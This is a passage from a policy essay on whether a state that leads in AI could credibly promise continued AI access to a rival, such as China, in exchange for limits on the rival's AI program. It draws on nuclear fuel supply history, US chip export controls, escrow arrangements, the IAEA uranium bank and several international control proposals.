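Iranian officials have used this history for two decades to argue for enriching uranium at home. They cite Eurodif, the American refusal to fuel the Tehran research reactor, and the West German refusal to finish the Bushehr power station. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the United Nations General Assembly in 2005 that nuclear power would make a country wholly dependent if it had to get its fuel from states willing to coerce it. Iran had owned part of a foreign enrichment plant and still got no fuel. This helps explain why it would consider the regional consortium that Washington proposed in 2025 only if it could also keep enriching at home.

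The Eurodif argument was also convenient for Iran, because a government that wanted the option of a bomb would cite it just as readily as one that wanted only secure electricity. Iran built its own enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and it abandoned the Eurodif contracts before France did. Its only nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel, so it can accept a foreign supplier that it considers reliable enough. The case is therefore better evidence that a past cut-off strengthens the argument for self-reliance than of what Iran's leaders feared.

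A country can also manage longer without fuel deliveries than without an AI service. A reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, and its owner can store more, which is why international fuel banks are practical. This gave India time to find another supplier. If a supplier cuts off a model served over a network, the customer loses it the same day, and it can't stockpile answers in advance. The customer could store a copy of the weights, but the coercer is likely to withhold them for fear of helping a forbidden AI program.

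### Who gets access to AI models?

American companies and officials already restrict access to models by nationality. Anthropic did not serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore lose a service because of its ownership, regardless of how it used the service. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that no other leading AI company had gone that far.

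The Commerce Department letter that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also restricted foreign access in general, not just Chinese access. That month the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). If the United States' friends have to discuss who qualifies for access, a rival has good reason to doubt that it would keep its own access in a dispute.

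China made a competing offer as that summit ended, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing was setting up. In Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through WAICO. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the organisation as a way for China to counterbalance American influence over global AI norms.

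China also promotes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. A country that downloads such a model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, so it is less exposed to losing access than a customer of an American API. It would still depend on China for newer versions. Chhabra says Beijing's wider technology policy aims to make China independent of foreign inputs and the rest of the world dependent on Chinese products. He represents a company that competes with Chinese developers, but American officials are also wary of relying on China. In October 2026 the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, and China's Commerce Ministry strongly opposed the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

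Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warned that sharing AI "may mirror dependency" and strengthen the two countries that already lead. They were concerned with poorer countries, which have to choose suppliers from one of those two. These countries have little chance of building the most advanced models themselves and may accept dependence in order to have AI at all. China already has an AI industry, so it has more to lose by becoming dependent.

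### Chips for a country under chip controls

The closest current parallel to a benefit guarantee is the American sale of selected AI chips to China. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Since July 2025 it has also permitted sales of chips that are useful but well below the best. The sales came with no promise of continued supply and no limits on China's AI program, so they test only part of the idea. But they show how a government under economic pressure responds when the state applying the pressure offers it something valuable.

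The first offer was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Washington blocked it in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. According to Quartz, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then explained on television that the United States wanted to stay a step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips", and to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". He ranked the H20 as America's fourth-best chip. The same day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 "deprecated" and said that taking market share from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei was important, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.

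Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting", according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. China's internet regulator told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop ordering H20s until it had finished a security review. The state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

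Lutnick was probably trying to persuade Americans who opposed the sales. Any coercer that offers benefits to a rival will have to justify them at home, and one of the easiest justifications is that they will keep the rival dependent, but the rival's leaders will hear it too. A coercer could avoid this problem by defending the benefits as a fair exchange for safety, but it would be harder to persuade voters who dislike the rival with that argument.

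President Trump agreed in December 2025 to sales of the more powerful H200. The US government began reviewing export applications case by case in January 2026 and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. It also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Few reached China at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

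By then Beijing was delaying the trade. It approved the first deliveries in August, one licence at a time. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences are understood to allow each Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia still forecast no revenue from selling data-centre chips to China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

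In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies plainly wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow.

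Beijing's refusal is better evidence of a fear of dependence than its officials' speeches, because it hurt Chinese companies, leaving them short of computing power they were willing to pay three times the old price for. But that fear was probably not the only motive. Keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose, and a government negotiating over export controls has reason not to seem desperate for the product.

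The details of the policy do suggest that dependence mattered. The Information had earlier reported, and Reuters repeated, that Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running them. A benefit guarantee would do the reverse, supplying chips or services for running models while trying to keep the target from training its own. Beijing seems willing to use foreign chips to build its own capabilities, but it wants the AI services its economy relies on every day to run on Chinese hardware.

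Washington then tightened its own controls on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap that had let Chinese companies use American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule combines the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe, because it lets the United States see who is using its chips and block access to them in more places.

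The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop others from getting around existing controls. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

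A day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. It had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, each would have sold for only $4,000, far less than an H200 costs, so either Nvidia sold most of those chips at another time or the reported number of chips is too high.

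Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They have until 10 January 2027 to extend their trade truce.

Washington has changed the rules on supply so often since April 2025 that a Chinese company planning a data centre that will run for five years could not sensibly rely on it, even if Beijing had no objection. A guarantee with fixed terms might have worked better, but nobody has offered China one. The sales show that a target may turn down a benefit its companies badly want, at least when it has its own industry to protect and hears the coercer describe dependence as the goal.

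### Dependence in both directions

The target can protect itself if the coercer also depends on it. China dominates the supply of several minerals that electronics and weapons makers need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If the United States cut off AI services, China could stop exporting the minerals, and each government would hesitate to act first.

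China's hold over minerals gives it some protection, but an American factory with gallium in stock can keep working for weeks or months after a cut-off, whereas a Chinese company would lose an American model at once. Both threats also weaken with use, because each cut-off gives the victim a reason to open a mine or train a model. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by China Money Network, thought that China badly needed to stop the "spiral" of American export controls, which suggests that its hold over minerals had not been enough to deter them.

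Chhabra calls exchanging advanced American technology for Chinese minerals a trap, because he thinks Beijing would keep to the deal only until it could make the technology itself. A rival offered guaranteed AI benefits has the same complaint about the state offering them. Each side expects the other to end the deal as soon as it can manage alone. Mutual dependence may sustain such a deal for some years, but only until one side finds a substitute.

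Hirschman later thought he had been too gloomy about weaker states. In a 1978 essay he observed that a dependent country usually cares more about escaping than the dominant country cares about keeping it dependent, because the relationship is a small part of the dominant country's business. That fits China's steady effort to replace American chips while American policy has repeatedly changed direction. His observation is less reassuring if the guarantee's terms forbid the target's most advanced AI work, because the agreement itself would block one of the main ways to escape dependence.

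The target's best protection against a cut-off is a model of its own. China has several that are only months behind the American frontier. Chatham House wrote that Kimi K3, a large Chinese model announced in July 2026 for open-weight release, could compete with the latest models from the leading American laboratories. Losing access to American models would therefore hurt China much less than it would hurt a country with no alternative.

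But a good substitute also makes access a weaker inducement. In the earlier example, the coercer's services raised the target's output from 100 to 120. If the target's own models could raise it to 112, access would add only 8 and would do much less to persuade the target to accept limits on its AI program. Hirschman's point that gain and dependence grow together applies here too, since the countries that can most safely accept American AI services are also those that need them least.

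The target can reduce its dependence somewhat by making it easier to switch away from the foreign service. It could have companies run a domestic model alongside the foreign one, or keep enough trained people to take over important work. It would then still gain from the better service but lose less if the service stopped. Maintaining two systems costs money, though, and each company would prefer to leave the expense to others, so the government would probably have to require companies to do it.

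A model is also only a partial fallback without enough chips to run it, and China is short of chips. In September 2026, Lutnick argued that Chinese open-weight models cannot take the lead because they learn from American ones. "It's teacher-student," he said in Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). He was promoting American technology, and nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on copying. But if he is even partly right, a cut-off would slow improvement in the models China would fall back on.

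Time is a bigger problem for the fallback than copying. China's own models would fall further behind during a freeze, so China might be safe from dependence when it accepted the offer but deeply dependent by the time it wanted to leave.

The freeze would also affect other countries. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Chatham House cites an estimate by the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones. If China stopped improving or publishing its models, those companies would have fewer alternatives to American suppliers, and their governments would have their own reasons to object to the deal.

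## How could the promise be made harder to break?

A coercer can make its promise of AI benefits more believable by handing over things it can't take back, or by arranging to lose something valuable if it breaks its word. Both are difficult with AI. Weights and chips are hard to take back, but they help the target rebuild the program it agreed to limit. Treaties and shares do little to help it rebuild, but a coercer with a large lead could abandon them without losing much.

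The judgments below are rough, and assume that the coercer leads in AI.

| Device | What breaking the promise costs the coercer | Does it survive a large lead? | AI capability given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small matched steps | The target's next concession | Poorly, as the target's restraint becomes less valuable | Little at each step |
| Halting without dismantling | The target resumes its program | Poorly, as the target's program falls behind | None, but the target keeps what it has |
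| Delivery before compliance | Nothing, but it can't recover what it delivered | Yes, for benefits the target can keep | Depends on the benefit |
| Money held by a third party | The deposit | Only if the deposit grows with the lead | None directly |
| Weights held by a third party | Control over the target's access to that model | Partly, since the model ages | Very high if the target gets the weights |
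| Chips on the target's soil | Future sales, but not the target's use of existing chips | For a few years | High |
| Chips with built-in limits | The same, unless it can switch them off | Depends on who controls the limits | Lower, if the limits work |
| Shares in AI companies | The confidence of other foreign investors | Poorly | None directly |
| Ratified treaty | Reputation and a political fight at home | Poorly | None |

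### Small steps and a paused program

Two governments that distrust each other can split one large exchange into many small ones. Suppose the target is to give up things worth 100 to it in return for benefits worth 120. If it gives up everything first and the coercer cheats, it can lose 100. If the two sides trade in ten equal steps, it can lose only 10 before it notices and stops. A coercer that cheated at the third step would keep one delivery but lose the seven concessions still to come. Ukraine exchanged its warheads for reactor fuel in roughly this way.

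This reasoning fails at the last step, when the coercer has nothing more to gain, so an exchange without a fixed end is safer. Under an AI guarantee, the coercer could provide each month of service in exchange for a month's pause in the target's most advanced research.

Such steps are less reversible than they look, though. The target can't recover a month of missed research, even if the coercer later restores a month of missed service. The target never has more than one month's service at risk, but after three years of monthly exchanges it has given up three years of progress. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops sharing once the gap is too wide, and many small steps can open that gap as easily as one large concession.

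The target protects itself better by halting its program than by dismantling it. It keeps its chips, engineers and trained models, and only agrees not to start large new training runs. But an AI program would lose its readiness faster than North Korea's idle reactor did, because engineers leave and chips become obsolete. The target could slow this decline by using the idle chips to run existing models and letting its engineers build narrow ones.

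The coercer would object, correctly, that a program kept this ready is also ready for cheating. But inspectors could not remove this danger entirely without also removing the target's means of enforcing the promise. After a strike, there may be little left to keep ready, so the coercer might have to let the target rebuild some of the destroyed data centres, which would be hard to explain to its own voters.

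### Paying first

The coercer could deliver benefits before the target complies, since it can't break a promise it has already kept. Early delivery protects the target only if the target can keep what it receives. It can keep money, medicines or chips, but the coercer can revoke a permission like Iran's oil waiver.

If the coercer pays in advance, it risks getting nothing in return and looking reluctant to carry out its threat, but a modest payment limits both risks. If a pause costs the target $5 billion a month, the coercer could pay $15 billion up front to cover three months while inspectors confirm that the pause is real. That might get an agreement started, but the target would still have little evidence that it would have access to AI services in the fifth year.

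### Money in a third country

Neither government has to go first if a third party holds the payment. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money became available once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Most of it went to settle or secure Iran's foreign loans, and Iran received about $2.9 billion.

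Algeria had to confirm only one event, which everyone could see. Iran was to spend the $6 billion sent to Qatar in 2023 over a longer period, so Washington had time to get it frozen again. With an AI guarantee, the third party might have to resist such pressure for years. The target also has to trust the third party. In June 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*, Kazakhstan came up as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium, but Iran has since insisted that the uranium will not leave the country.

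The coercer could also deposit money that the target would receive if the AI services stopped. The deposit has to be larger than the coercer's gain from breaking its promise, and that gain is likely to grow with its lead. A deposit of $200 billion would be enough while the gain was $50 billion, but not if it grew to $500 billion. The coercer could promise to add to the deposit every year, but it would have the least reason to do so when the target most needed the protection.

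### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA already runs a reserve meant to guarantee supplies of another sensitive technology, nuclear fuel. The bank, at a metallurgical plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. The agency owns and operates the bank under an agreement with Kazakhstan (Rauf 2015). Donors gave $150 million, which the IAEA estimates is enough for at least 20 years of operation. They included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation.

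A country can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supplies to one of its power plants and it has failed to get fuel from the market or another government. It also needs a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, and the agency's latest report must have found that the country diverted no declared nuclear material. The agency's 35-country Board of Governors must not be considering any problem with inspections there. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and can't enrich the uranium further unless the agency agrees.

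The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. Because the Board approved the conditions in advance and doesn't vote on each request, a supplier that has cut off a customer can't simply organise a majority against releasing the fuel.

The bank began operating in December 2019. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant later reported that no country had asked for any of the bank's uranium. The lack of requests isn't a sign of failure, since an IAEA memo had described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". But it leaves open whether a Director General would release fuel against the wishes of a powerful member.

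Some of the countries that fuel banks were meant to reassure distrusted them. In November 2009 the IAEA's Board voted on a Russian plan for a reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. The uranium would stay in Russia until a customer needed it, then pass to the IAEA at the port of St Petersburg and immediately on to the customer. Eight countries voted against the plan. *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reports that countries that didn't support it feared it would erode their rights under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some early supporters of fuel banks had indeed wanted customers to give up enriching uranium themselves.

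A year later the Board approved the bank that now operates in Kazakhstan. The plan stated that customers would keep the right to develop their own fuel production. Twenty-eight countries voted for it, none voted against, and six abstained. But none of the eight earlier opponents voted in favour, according to the voting record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board.

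The bank won approval without requiring its customers to give up enrichment. A benefit guarantee has to make such a demand, since its purpose is to get the target to limit its AI program. The bank's conditions also exclude some of the countries most exposed to a political cut-off. India lost its American fuel after its 1974 nuclear test, but it can't use the bank because it hasn't opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Iran also failed to qualify because of doubts about its program, and its delegate called the bank "a new problem", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*.

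### Could a bank hold AI models?

With an AI bank, the coercer could deposit a copy of one of its models with an international agency in a neutral country, along with enough chips to run it. If the coercer cut off the target, and inspectors had found no serious breach by the target, the head of the agency could start providing the model over a network within days. The agency would keep the weights, so the target could use the model but not copy it directly. The coercer could then no longer end all access by ordering its own companies to stop service.

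Properly stored uranium remains useful for many years, but an AI model soon falls behind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that the leading models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. It also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost $100 million to match after two years and $10 million after four.

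The coercer would therefore have to deposit a new model every few months, and if it planned to break its promise, it could stop making deposits first. The agency could treat a late deposit as a breach, but it could give the target only the last model it had received. That model might still keep the target's hospitals and companies running while the target restarted its own research. The bank would be more useful if the coercer had slowed its own AI development, because the stored model would then stay current for longer.

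The target also needs chips to run the model. Trend pointed out that fuel banks had a similar gap, because customers had no guarantee that anyone would turn the uranium into fuel rods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, a reserve of 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion, some 20 times what donors gave the uranium bank. The agency could rent out the chips in normal times and reclaim them in an emergency, but it would have to replace them every few years.

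Deciding when to provide the model would be harder than storing it. The uranium bank refuses any country with an inspection problem before the Board. A state being coerced over AI would probably be in such a dispute already, and if not, the coercer could start one to block access to the model. The rules would have to deny access only if inspectors found a breach, perhaps within 30 days, so that an accusation alone wouldn't be enough. The host country would also have to withstand pressure from the coercer, and its neighbours might have to as well. The uranium bank's first delivery, for example, took four weeks to reach Kazakhstan from France and passed through Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

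### Chips on the target's soil

Chips inside the target's borders would protect it better than a reserve abroad. Suppose the target has enough chips to run AI models for its hospitals, factories and offices. Each chip lasts five years, and the target replaces a fifth of them every year. If the coercer stops deliveries, the target still has 80% of its capacity after one year and 40% after three. Even a coercer with a large lead couldn't take the chips back, although it might be able to sabotage them.

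A coercer would agree to this only if it was confident that the target wouldn't use the chips to train new models. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, says new tools could prove that chips are only running models. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its equipment records network traffic and reruns some of the computation to check that the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat verification equipment on racks of H100 servers, and the team will publish its findings even if they are negative.

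Amodo develops the technology it describes. A guarantee to China would have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips, and neither project is close to that scale. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need continued physical access to chips until better controls exist.

Limits built into the chips could reduce the need for inspectors, but they could also weaken the promise. If a chip needs the coercer's permission to keep working, the coercer can block training but can also shut the chip off entirely. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown functions.

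One option is to store the rules in a tamper-resistant part of each chip and require cryptographic signatures from both governments to change them. The coercer then couldn't switch off the chips by itself, and the target couldn't unlock them for training without the coercer's agreement. But the tamper protection would have to hold even if the target studied the chips for years in its own laboratories.

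### Shares and treaties

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments. One country might own up to 20% of a company. If the company won the race, its shares would become more valuable, so the rival would gain from the coercer's success, which it wouldn't with a fixed deposit of money.

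However, the rival's shares might give it very little power. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and some special shares have 1,000. Suppose a company issues a billion ordinary shares and ten million special shares. A rival that buys a fifth of the ordinary shares gets about a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. The coercer's government could also forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad, in which case the rival would receive dividends but its own companies would go without the technology.

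Bostrom thinks that established property rights may be more reliable than a new institution, and that rich and powerful shareholders would oppose confiscation. Their opposition would protect the rival better against nationalisation of the whole company than against seizure of its own stake. If the coercer cancelled only the rival's 20%, every other shareholder's claim on the profits would grow by a quarter. Some would still object because they feared being next. But in 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, so even property held by a major power isn't safe in a serious conflict.

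Bostrom suggests that the company could place some data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the coercer broke its word. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send the company's data centres a signal they need to keep running. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed signals from at least four, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs. This would make a breach very damaging to the coercer without giving away any AI technology. But the target would need five other countries to join it, and the coercer would control the buildings and might find a way to disable the shutdown mechanism.

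Bostrom concedes that letting rivals invest would not persuade them to give up their own programs today, though it might make those programs less urgent or smaller. It could persuade them in a crisis if everyone came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous. He says he is proposing the model for comparison with other options, not because he is highly confident in it.

A ratified treaty is a more familiar way to bind a government. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so winning that vote shows that support for the deal extends beyond the president. The 2015 agreement with Iran had no such vote. But ratification doesn't prevent a government from withdrawing. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Under American law, Congress can also override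 a treaty by passing a later statute. A treaty could require a year's notice before the coercer ended its AI services, to give the target time to prepare, but a coercer with a decisive lead could ignore that requirement too.

### Three plans for international control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and promote peaceful ones. The American report behind the plan recommended spreading the authority's plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would then gain a smaller advantage, because other countries would have plants too. Bostrom's proposal to disperse data centres uses similar reasoning.

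The Baruch Plan failed partly because of who had to act first. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union had to accept inspections and forgo a bomb of its own. Soviet leaders wanted a ban on the weapons first. They also objected to Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishments for violators, since they expected most members to side with the United States. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two superpowers never agreed on it.

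Better terms might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes from the years 1944 to 1951 that such radical schemes can win broad support, though it may be "tenuous and cynical". A benefit guarantee has a similar problem if the target must stop its research while the coercer keeps its lead. If the United States had already bombed Soviet laboratories in 1946, Moscow would have been even less willing to open them to inspectors.

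Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and give its members access. They mainly want to help countries that the market serves badly. More speculatively, they suggest offering membership to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A target might trust such an organisation more than it trusts a rival, especially if the organisation owned its models. If the organisation only bought access from American companies, the US government could still order them to stop selling it.

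The Collaborative would be hard to offer to a state under attack. Ho and colleagues say it might have to exclude countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, and a coercer that had just attacked a country's data centres would probably have accused that country of having such purposes. The target might be able to join only with the coercer's consent, which would make the Collaborative a supplier less independent of the coercer.

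Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, have drafted a treaty that would make China less dependent on American promises by limiting AI development in both countries. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and allow clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips only in monitored facilities.

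China would keep its own models and chips, and the American lead would largely stop growing, so the United States would have less reason to break its promise. Each country would have a veto on the council that governs the treaty. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and members could use sanctions or stronger measures against any that tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

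A state already under attack might value that veto more than any offer of AI services. But it would have to reveal the location of its chips to an organisation that its attacker helps to run. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. After a strike, the target would be unlikely to start by listing its data centres, so the coercer would first have to stop its attacks and pause its own largest training runs in a way the target could check.
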